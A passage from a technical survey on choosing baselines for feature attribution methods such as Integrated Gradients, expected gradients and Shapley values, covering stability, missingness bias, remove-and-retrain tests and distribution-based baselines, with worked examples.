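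The scores can jump where the network has a kink. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of $f = |x_1 - x_2|$ with the baseline (0, 0). IG gives the scores (−1, 1.005) at the input (1, 1.005), and (1, −0.995) at (1, 0.995). Both scores change sign, although the output is 0.005 in both cases. This happens because the two paths run close to the kink at $x_1 = x_2$ for their whole length, on opposite sides. With the baseline (0, 1), both paths are on the same side of the kink for almost their whole length, so the scores are close, at (−1, 0.005) and about (−0.99, −0.005).

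A different baseline won't always help. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and that the network itself changes that quickly between them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) therefore changed the training, using a higher learning rate, which tends to lead to flatter solutions. To measure stability, they scaled the maps from before and after an attack to length 1 and searched for the largest distance between them that an attack could produce, with a penalty for changing the output. The measure ranges from 0 to about 2. On a set of ten image classes, the higher learning rate cut the average for gradient-based attributions from 0.61 to 0.10 in a ResNet-50, an image network built from convolutions, and from 0.11 to 0.07 in a vision transformer. Accuracy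 rose in both. Maps based on the transformer's attention weights did not reliably improve. These weights must add up to 1, and their stability depends on how strongly they can concentrate on a few parts of the image.

A test of baselines has to hold the network fixed because the results depend heavily on it. Choi and colleagues kept the network fixed and reported that their unlearned baselines withstand attacks better than IG's usual baseline.

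### The seed or starting point

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) calls a baseline method deterministic if it always returns the same baseline for the same input, and stochastic otherwise. By this definition, a black image is deterministic and uniform noise is stochastic. A search that starts from a random point is also stochastic unless the user fixes the seed. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible, but another seed might have led to a different explanation.

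Searching for a baseline can give unstable results because many inputs can meet the same condition. Suppose a model outputs $x_1x_2$, and a program looks for a baseline where this output is zero by reducing its square in small steps. If the search starts at (0.3, 1), it ends near (0, 0.95), and the attributions for the input (1, 1) are about (0.98, 0.02). If it starts at (1, 0.3), it ends near (0.95, 0), and the attributions are about (0.02, 0.98). Both searches find a baseline with an output near zero, and both sets of attributions add up to 1, but they rank the two features in opposite order (a rank correlation of −1).

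Extra conditions can narrow the choice of baseline. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of three bell-shaped components, in which four points had the target output. Limiting the distance from the input left two, and requiring all three components to match, not just their total, left one. Real networks have far more possible inputs, so it is safer to run a search with several seeds and report the average rank correlation between the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey count different orderings across runs with identical settings as true instability of the method.

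### The choice among reasonable baselines

Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five tabular data sets, with 1,993 to 50,000 rows and 11 to 561 features. The data covered movement sensor readings, card transactions, crime in US communities, spam emails and criminal defendants. They used IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to explain a network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values.

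For each method they tried six baselines: a constant, the training data's expectation, a blurred input, Gaussian noise around the input, uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline. They averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders because columns in a table have no natural neighbours. They then replaced the K percent of features with the highest attribution scores with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. A steep fall suggests that the model needed those features.

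All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. The expectation, Gaussian, constant and blurred baselines were competitive on average. Uniform noise and maximum distance often struggled to beat a random control, even though uniform noise had done well in an earlier test on images. Haug and colleagues suspect that these two baselines produce values unlike anything in the data. On the card transactions, where 99.8% of rows belonged to one class, all the baselines did equally well.

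Some of the agreement arises because the researchers had standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero would nearly match the expectation baseline. Blurring over many column orders also pushes every value towards a constant. The test is further limited as a measure of stability because two baselines can rank the features quite differently and still produce the same fall in F1. It also needs its own replacement values, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of these values can change which attribution method ranks first.

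Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider sensitivity to the baseline a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline, or if they present the scores as the one correct attribution. They argue that the scores should change with the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question. Conversely, IG and SHAP produced similar scores in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* when they shared a baseline, as IG and Deep SHAP did in the climate study. Before concluding that two attributions disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output relative to the same baseline, and that neither has a large approximation error.

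This argument holds for baselines that stand for different comparisons, such as the climate of 1850–1880 and that of 2070–2100. It is less useful for Haug and colleagues' six baselines, which were all candidates for representing a missing value. When such candidates give different attributions, the user still doesn't know which to believe. So it is fair to require that attributions agree among baselines that express the same comparison. The toy model of blood sugar meets this requirement, because healthy baselines of 90 and 100 give the same attribution for the patient with a level of 0.

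### A baseline equal to the input

A baseline can be stable and still explain nothing. Suppose a program always uses the input as its own baseline, so that x′ = x. Every difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and so is every attribution. The step error is zero even with a single step, and the attributions stay at zero if someone alters the image slightly, because the baseline changes with it. There is no search, so the attributions don't depend on a seed. Completeness also holds, because f(x) − f(x) = 0. Rank correlation is undefined when all the attributions are tied, but this baseline gets a perfect result on any measure of how much the attributions change.

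Baselines that are merely close to the input have a milder form of the same fault, because the whole path between them may lie where the function is flat. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at x = 2, any baseline above 1 gives a score of 0 with no step error, while the more informative baseline of 0 has some step error. Someone choosing between them on stability alone would pick the useless one. Search methods that limit the baseline's distance from the input get some of their stability from that limit, whatever the search finds.

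Mehrpanah and colleagues ran into the same problem when they changed the model. Replacing the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function reduced the sensitivity of its attributions to 0.00, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They therefore report accuracy alongside stability.

Stability is still necessary. If a new seed or a few more steps would reverse the order of the features, the scores are weak evidence about the model. But if stability were the only criterion, the best baseline would be the input itself. The user also has to check whether the baseline lacks the features whose effect they want to measure, and whether it differs from the input in any other way.

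## What it means for a baseline to be free of confounding

Two changes are confounded when they happen together, so that nobody can tell which of them caused an effect. If a patient starts a new drug and a new diet in the same week and then feels better, the improvement could be due to either or both. Replacing an input with its baseline can cause the same problem. The user wants to see what happens when certain features are missing, but the replacement values may change something else as well.

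Researchers use the word "confounding" in several ways. In causal inference, a confounder is usually a common cause. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings, so the two rise together although neither causes the other. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for information that leaks through the shape of the removed area. A broader sense is the most useful for choosing a baseline. In this sense, a baseline is free of confounding if the change in output comes only from the absence of the features in question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes the ideal baseline as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features responsible for the input's prediction.

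### Baselines with a signal of their own

Suppose a network's score for "flatworm" is f = t − g, where t measures worm-like texture and g measures grid lines. The photograph has t = 1 and g = 0. If the baseline contains a grid but no worm (t = 0, g = 1), IG attributes 1 to the texture and 1 to the grid lines. Half of the total attribution comes from grid lines that are only in the baseline. If the features were pixels, that half would appear as stripes across the heatmap, and a reader could easily mistake them for something in the photograph.

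The simplest check is to run the network on the baseline alone and look at the probabilities of all the classes. A near-zero score for the explained class, such as "flatworm", isn't enough, because the network could still assign 99% probability to "crossword puzzle". Ancona and colleagues explain why an all-zero input often passes this check. If a network has no additive bias terms and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces exactly zero for every class. Networks with bias terms often produce outputs close to zero, so Ancona and colleagues consider an all-zero baseline a reasonable choice, although an arbitrary one.

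Even a small error in the baseline can distort attributions. *AttributionLab* (2023) used synthetic images whose background colour, (20, 20, 20), was the true baseline by design. IG passed a test of whether its scores matched the features known to matter when that colour was the baseline, but failed with the slightly darker default of (0, 0, 0). With a black baseline, every background pixel differs from its baseline value and can receive attribution.

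Checking the bare baseline is also not enough, because many methods, including Shapley values, mix baseline values with real ones. A network may give a neutral output for an all-black image but still respond to black patches on a photograph. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of blacking out a bird's forehead, eyes and beak, which may create a black line that the network treats as a new feature.

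### Missingness bias

The output can also change because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting error missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked some out. A ResNet-50 then mistook a flatworm for a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whether the blacked-out patches were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. The crossword label suggests that the network was responding to the black squares themselves.

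Jain and colleagues detected the bias in two ways. They compared how often the network predicted each class before and after they removed random patches. With half of each image gone, the predictions shifted from a roughly even spread towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They also removed patches starting with the least important, and the labels still changed quickly, which a loss of evidence can hardly explain.

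Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express the shift in class frequencies as a single number. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and $q_c$ the share after masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a model calls half of the clean brain scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. In one of their scans, black patches over irrelevant areas changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. That control is important, because a good model should answer "healthy" more often if the tumours themselves disappear. The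 measure also misses errors that cancel, such as equal numbers of mistakes in each direction.

Missingness bias can make explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which hides random regions of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They used eight colours to hide the regions and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For a ResNet-50, explanations from different colours agreed little more than random ones would.

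A vision transformer can avoid the problem because it processes an image as a set of separate patches and can run with some of them left out. In the same experiments, a transformer mostly kept its original predictions when patches were dropped. IG can't use this method directly because it adds up gradients over intermediate values, and a patch that is either present or absent has none.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They pass the logits z through a linear correction, Wz + b, and train W and b so that masked inputs get the label the model gave to the clean input. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the network did. But the attributions then describe the corrected model, and the training target is the clean input's label even when the mask covers the tumour in a medical image.

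### Removing features and retraining

Retraining a network on altered images brings them into its training distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution and replaces a given share of the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. A better attribution method is supposed to make accuracy fall faster as the share grows.

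"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports a control experiment in which a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks retrained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar. Without retraining, the fall in accuracy would have been wrongly attributed to lost information. In the main experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients with a black baseline did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

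Retraining can also mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses one feature and ignores an exact copy of it. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature, but when ROAR removes that feature, the retrained model learns to use the copy and accuracy stays the same, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and they recommend removing different fractions of the features to find the point where it does. They also note that the retrained model isn't the one the attributions explain.

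The replacement values can leak information too. Rong and colleagues imagine a task with two classes, an object on the left and an object on the right. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR covers it up, but the position of the covered area still gives away the class. They separate the two sources of information with

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x'),$$

where C is the class, M the mask, x′ here the altered image, and I the information that one quantity carries about another. In the example, the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known, so the first term is 0. The mask alone reveals the class, which is worth 1 bit if both sides are equally common. The last term is 0 because a constant colour makes the mask visible in the altered image. The new network can therefore classify every image correctly, and the test gives a good attribution method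 a terrible result.

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills in the removed pixels with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels, so that the mask is hard to see. They found that this let them skip the retraining and save 99% of the computation.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, but it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The likely reason is that blurring changes the shape of the mask. On a set of bird photographs, networks reached 71% accuracy when retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels, but only 28% when the images were missing a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, so a method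 can get a better score just by marking compact areas.

### Intervening and conditioning

When features are correlated, choosing better replacement colours still leaves open how to define removal. For example, age and work experience tend to rise together. If a model receives an applicant's age but not their experience, we have to decide whether to draw the missing value from all applicants or only from applicants of that age.

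Shapley methods evaluate the model with many different sets of known features, so they need a way to fill in the missing values. They can draw these values from the whole dataset, which is called intervening, or from similar cases, which is called conditioning. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same result only if the features are independent.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a small example to argue for intervening. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The table shows the expected output for the input (1, 1).

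| Known features | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 0.25 | 0 |

When conditioning, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the unused feature gets half of the credit.

Their causal argument separates the real features of a person from the numbers that a program receives. In the world, age influences experience. Inside the program, the only causal links run from the input numbers to the output, and anyone could type in a different age without touching the experience field. To find the effect of the age field, they would set it to a value and let the other fields vary as they usually do in the data:

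$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})].$$

Here T is the set of known features, and "do" means setting their values instead of observing them. Conditioning on the known features also shifts the distribution of the others, so it can attribute an effect of experience to age, which is confounding in the textbook sense. SHAP's original theory used conditioning, which its software approximated by intervening. Janzing and colleagues argue that intervening was the right method.

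They also tested both approaches on linear models of simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. Intervening came closer to the true attributions, but they had defined each true attribution as the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, that is exactly the formula for Shapley values with intervention. The experiment therefore shows how far conditioning departs from this definition, but can't show that the definition is right.

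The main objection to intervening is that it creates impossible inputs. In the example, it evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The model $6x_1 - 5x_2$ gives the same output as the model $x_1$ on all real data, but intervening gives it Shapley values of 3 and −2.5 at (1, 1), compared with 0.5 and 0 for $x_1$. Conditioning gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. Intervening avoids crediting unused features, but the scores then depend on how the model behaves far from its data, where missingness bias arises.

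Using a single fixed baseline is also an intervention, since it replaces the missing features without regard to the known ones. IG likewise gives zero attribution to any feature the model ignores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that "interventional" Shapley values, despite their name, ignore real-world causal links between features, and it reserves "causal" for a version that includes them.

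### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on what the user wants to explain. Intervening is true to the model because it credits only the features that the model uses, while conditioning shares credit among features that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

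A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, one of them computed by intervention, and set the features to their means one by one in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected because, in a logistic regression, a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its mean. An applicant who follows the other ranking may work hard to change a feature that the lender's model doesn't use.

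In biology, the researcher often cares more about the disease than about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional Shapley values, because a causal gene could get credit even if the lasso had given the weight to a gene correlated with it. Another solution is to fit an elastic net instead, which spreads the weight over correlated genes.

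Conditioning can also reveal hidden proxies. Using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would die within five years, given their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditioning gave credit to body mass index, although the model never received it as an input. The same effect could expose a model that uses other features to stand in for a protected one, such as race. Chen and colleagues admit that a simple analysis of correlations could do this too.

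*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. For judging baselines, the case for intervening is stronger, because the usual aim is to explain a particular network. Chen and colleagues consider intervening the best choice for most explanations of models, but it does not determine which replacement values to use.

### Learning baseline values

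Ren and colleagues search for replacement values that remove a feature's effects without creating new ones. They describe a model's output as a sum of patterns, each of which contributes only when all of its features are present. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their real values, the effect of the pattern S is

$$U_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S').$$

For two features p and q, the effect of their joint pattern is v(p, q) − v(p) − v(q) + v(∅), the part of the output that appears only when both are present. Each pattern's effect is divided equally among its features, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

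Ren and colleagues use the example $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either feature brings the output to zero. The only pattern is {p, q}, with effect w, so each feature's Shapley value is w/2. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the same function appears to have four patterns: a constant of 2w, effects of −4w for p alone and −3w for q alone, and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. Ren and colleagues prove that, for products of this kind, m wrong baseline values can split one pattern into as many as $2^m$. They therefore define a feature's true absence as the value that leaves the fewest patterns.

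Counting every pattern would take far too long for an image, so they use the fact that wrong baseline values tend to break large patterns into many small ones. They look at how much the output changes when one feature joins a small set of others. With the wrong baseline above, adding p to an otherwise masked input changes the output by −4w, and with the right one it changes nothing. They propose two losses, either of which can guide the search by gradient descent:

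- The Shapley loss averages these changes over all sets of the same size and penalises the size of the average.
- The marginal loss penalises the change for each set separately, so positive and negative changes can't cancel.

Both apply only to sets of features up to a chosen size, such as a fifth of the features in an image, because large patterns should remain.

To check for spurious patterns, Ren and colleagues masked random squares in 20 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They added up the strength of all the patterns in the masked images, subtracted the strength in white noise, and divided by the strength in the originals. A lower ratio indicates weaker spurious patterns.

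| Replacement values | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On the digit images, a baseline of zero left stronger patterns than the original images had. The learned values left the weakest patterns, as expected, because the search was designed to reduce them.

Ren and colleagues tested baseline values on And-Or trees, simple classifiers they built by hand for each digit, for which the correct attributions are known. A tree adds up the brightness of the pixels that are bright in the average picture of its digit, and recognises the digit only if the total is high enough. Losing any one of these pixels can cause the tree to fail, so they all get equal attribution and every other pixel gets zero. A computed Shapley value counted as correct if it was within 0.01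 of the known attribution. The learned baseline values gave correct results for 96.84% of pixels, compared with 93.37% for SHAP's replacement values, 92.99% for zero and 92.93% for the mean.

That advantage nearly disappears in the paper's appendix, where the learned values score 90.87% and the others score 90.82% to 90.86%, apparently because the tree there also required each pixel to be bright in the input itself. Most pixels of a digit are background with a true value of zero, which probably explains why every method scored above 90%. The true values and the search both rest on the assumption that the explanation with the fewest patterns is correct. The test therefore measures how well the search finds such an explanation, not whether having the fewest patterns is the right way to define absence.

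Both losses also have a trivial solution in which the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and the losses are zero. Learning one baseline for a whole data set rules this out, because a single baseline can't match every input, but a search for one input's own baseline would need some other safeguard. The method is also slow, taking about an hour on one graphics card for a table with 12 features and nearly four hours for CIFAR-10.

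Searches that started from zero and from the mean usually ended at similar values, but a few features had more than one solution. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two products, one with the factor a − 0.5 and the other with the factor a + 0.5. The first product is zero when a is 0.5 and the second is zero when a is −0.5, so no single value of a removes both, and the two values are equally good by this criterion.

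## Using a distribution of inputs as the baseline

When two baseline values are equally good, the user can compute the attributions from each and average them. Averaging over several draws also suits a random noise baseline, because any single draw hides some pixels by chance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this as using the distribution itself as the baseline. The user then assumes only that an unknown pixel follows some distribution D, rather than that it is black. The user still has to choose D, however, and the article raises the possibility that averaging has only postponed the problem.

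### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, named the averaged version of IG expected gradients (EG) and took D to be the training data. The definition is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big] = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

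The second form treats IG's integral over the path as an average too, with every α between 0 and 1 equally likely. A program can therefore estimate both averages at once. It draws a baseline and an α, computes the product in the brackets, and repeats this k times:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j (x - x'^{\,j})\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

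Each draw costs one gradient. Running IG separately from 500 baselines with 100 steps each would cost 50,000.

Completeness survives in a new form. The IG scores for each baseline add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages add up to

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')].$$

The average output over the distribution need not be near zero, although the 2017 IG paper recommended a baseline with near-zero output. If a classifier has two equally common classes, its average confidence in either is about 0.5, so the attributions for an output of 0.9 add up to about 0.4.

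EG needs more gradients than IG to reach the same accuracy. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so IG is exact after one step. The EG estimate adds up to f(x) minus the average output of the k sampled baselines, and that average typically differs from the average over D by s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the outputs over D. With s = 0.4, the error is about 0.04 after 100 draws, and halving it takes 400 draws, whereas halving IG's step error usually takes only twice as many steps.

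Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, ran IG from each baseline, which takes more computation. They studied brain scans, where zero is a poor baseline because a resting brain is rarely inactive, and used 32 random baselines with 32 steps each. With this approach, the scores may pass the usual completeness check, adding up almost perfectly to f(x) minus the average output of those 32 baselines, even if the 32 represent D badly. Checking how much each feature's score varies between baselines is safer. *The Explanation Game* (2019) does this for Shapley values, computing them separately for each sampled reference and then quantifying the uncertainty of the mean.

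Erion and colleagues needed an estimate that was quick to compute because they wanted to use attributions during training, for instance to penalise a network whose scores differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. Drawing one reference per input was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. Using more references quickly slows training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training a ResNet-50 with 32 references took 1.12 seconds per step, about 130 times as long as with the paper's own attribution method.

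On synthetic data with correlated features, Erion and colleagues found that EG beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins (3.73 against 3.67 on one measure). These tests filled in missing features with means, resampled values or imputed values, which may favour EG because its baseline also comes from the data. Hsieh and colleagues varied the replacement value in similar tests on their own models. IG and SHAP with a zero baseline did much better when the replacement was close to zero, while EG's results changed less.

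### Whether averaging cures the blind spot

For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the gradient comes out of the expectation and leaves

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the feature's baseline values. This is exactly the IG score from a single baseline at the mean. Sundararajan and Najmi note the same equivalence for Shapley values when the features are independent. Thousands of draws only approximate what one run would have given, and a feature at its mean scores zero however large its coefficient is.

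Nonlinear models behave differently. Let $G_i(x')$ be the average partial derivative along the path from x′ to x. Then

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, G_i).$$

The first term is still zero when the feature is at its mean. The covariance remains if the slope along the path depends on where the path starts.

Suppose the risk from blood sugar is |s − 100|/100, so that both low and high levels are dangerous. The patient has a level of 100, and the two reference patients have levels of 50 and 150. Using the mean of the reference levels, 100, as the baseline gives blood sugar a score of zero. The risk is 0.5 lower at the patient's level than at either reference level, so EG gives −0.5. This averaged score correctly shows that the patient's normal level lowers the risk relative to the group.

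If the risk were s/100 instead, the two scores would be 0.5 and −0.5, and their average would be zero. That is a correct comparison with the average output, but it doesn't show that blood sugar distinguishes this patient from both of the others. Averaging therefore removes the blind spot only when deviations on either side of the feature's value don't cancel. Reporting the spread of the scores along with their mean would show the cancellation.

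### Gaussian noise and SmoothGrad

Deng and colleagues describe an independent Gaussian around the input as a common choice of distribution. Each baseline is then x′ = x + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The difference x − x′ is −ε, and the point on the path is x + (1 − α)ε, so the estimate becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(-\varepsilon_i^j\big)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x + (1 - \alpha^j)\varepsilon^j\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

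*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out the resemblance to SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner map. (The article leaves out the minus sign, which doesn't affect its maps because they show absolute values.) One variant of SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the noisy image:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i + \varepsilon_i^j\big)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x + \varepsilon^j\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

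SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy copy, whereas EG takes it at a random point between the copy and the original. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy pixel value, while EG multiplies it only by the noise.

The different multiplier matters a great deal. In a linear model, the noise averages to zero, so every EG score tends to zero as k grows. SmoothGrad's scores tend to $w_i x_i$, which is what IG gives with a black baseline. With Gaussian noise around the input, each feature's mean baseline value is its own value, so the blind spot covers the whole image. For a smooth nonlinear model and small σ, a first-order expansion of the gradient gives

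$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The scores then measure curvature at the input, which is rarely what someone asking about a label wants to know. A limited number of draws also leaves an error of about $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so a map of absolute values may partly show the size of the plain gradient. Clipping the noise to the valid pixel range changes these results for very dark and very bright pixels.

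The article suggests that SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because adding independent noise to each pixel stops the network from relying on a single pixel in a group of similar neighbours.

### Choosing the distribution

There are two different reasons to use a distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random baselines when no single baseline is compelling, which avoids having to choose one. *The Explanation Game* argues instead that the person who receives the explanation should deliberately choose the references to average over, because those references determine which contrast the scores explain.

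| Distribution | Question for the user | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Why does this output differ from the average output? | Differences from unlike groups can cancel |
| One contrasting class or group | What separates this input from that group? | Someone has to pick the group |
| Uniform noise | Why does this output differ from the output for meaningless images? | The baselines are off-distribution inputs |
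| Gaussian noise around the input | Why does this output differ from the average output nearby? | Linear effects cancel |

Comparing a rejected loan applicant with all applicants mixes people the bank approved with people it turned down. Comparing them only with approved applicants is closer to what they probably want to know. Users can also define a group by the model's behaviour, for example as inputs on which it is undecided. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the reference as a set of class probabilities, which can favour one chosen alternative class.

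The scores also depend on whether the program draws whole inputs or draws each feature independently. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. Drawing whole inputs gives an average output of 0.5 and EG scores of (0.25, 0.25). Drawing the features independently adds the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The average output falls to 0.25 and the scores rise to (0.375, 0.375). Two programs described as using the training data as their baseline can therefore produce scores with different totals.

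### Background events in particle physics

Particle physicists search for rare signal events from new particles among far more common background events from known processes. The background events are a natural contrasting group. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to tell signal from background in simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The signal was a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and the background came from ten known processes.

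An all-zero baseline makes little physical sense here because some features can't be zero, and an angle of zero is a specific direction. Bardhan and colleagues therefore drew about 20 events from each background process and averaged IG over the resulting 200 baselines, for 5,000 signal events. In one version, they weighted the processes equally. In the other, they weighted each process in proportion to its cross-section, a measure of how often it occurs, to compare the signal events with the mixture a real detector would record.

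The event's total transverse momentum ranked first with all three baselines, as the physicists expected for such heavy particles. Two other expected features, the lepton's momentum and the missing energy, were not in the top five with the zero baseline. Some jet masses were in the top five with both the zero baseline and the equally weighted average, although these masses hardly differ between signal and background. The jet masses ranked much lower when the average was weighted by cross-section.

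Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the k highest-ranked features. The averaged baselines gave better accuracy and sensitivity than the zero baseline until k reached about 15, and weighting by cross-section did slightly better than weighting equally. This shows that averaging picked features useful for separating the events. As with ROAR, the retraining makes this weaker evidence about which features the original network used. An ablation test on the original network gave no clear pattern, which they attributed to the many features with overlapping information.

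### Baselines that imitate Shapley coalitions

Shapley values already involve many intermediate inputs, each with some features present and the rest at their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi picture the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a cube. IG follows the diagonal, changing all features together, while Shapley values average over paths along the edges, where one feature changes at a time. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, IG attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

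In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to bring IG closer to Shapley values by using the coalitions as baselines. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients (SIG), builds each baseline by keeping some of the input's features and setting the others to a default. It then runs IG from every baseline to the full input and averages the scores. In the example, half the baselines would be (0, 0), a quarter (5, 0) and a quarter (0, 1). The averaged scores are 143.75 and 40.75, a ratio of 3.5, compared with 3.7 for Shapley values and 5 for IG. The SIG scores have a smaller sum because half the baselines already contain part of the input, but Liu and colleagues aim only to get the proportions right.

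With more features, the sampling becomes a problem. The Shapley formula gives a coalition of k out of n features the weight

$$w(k) = \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}.$$

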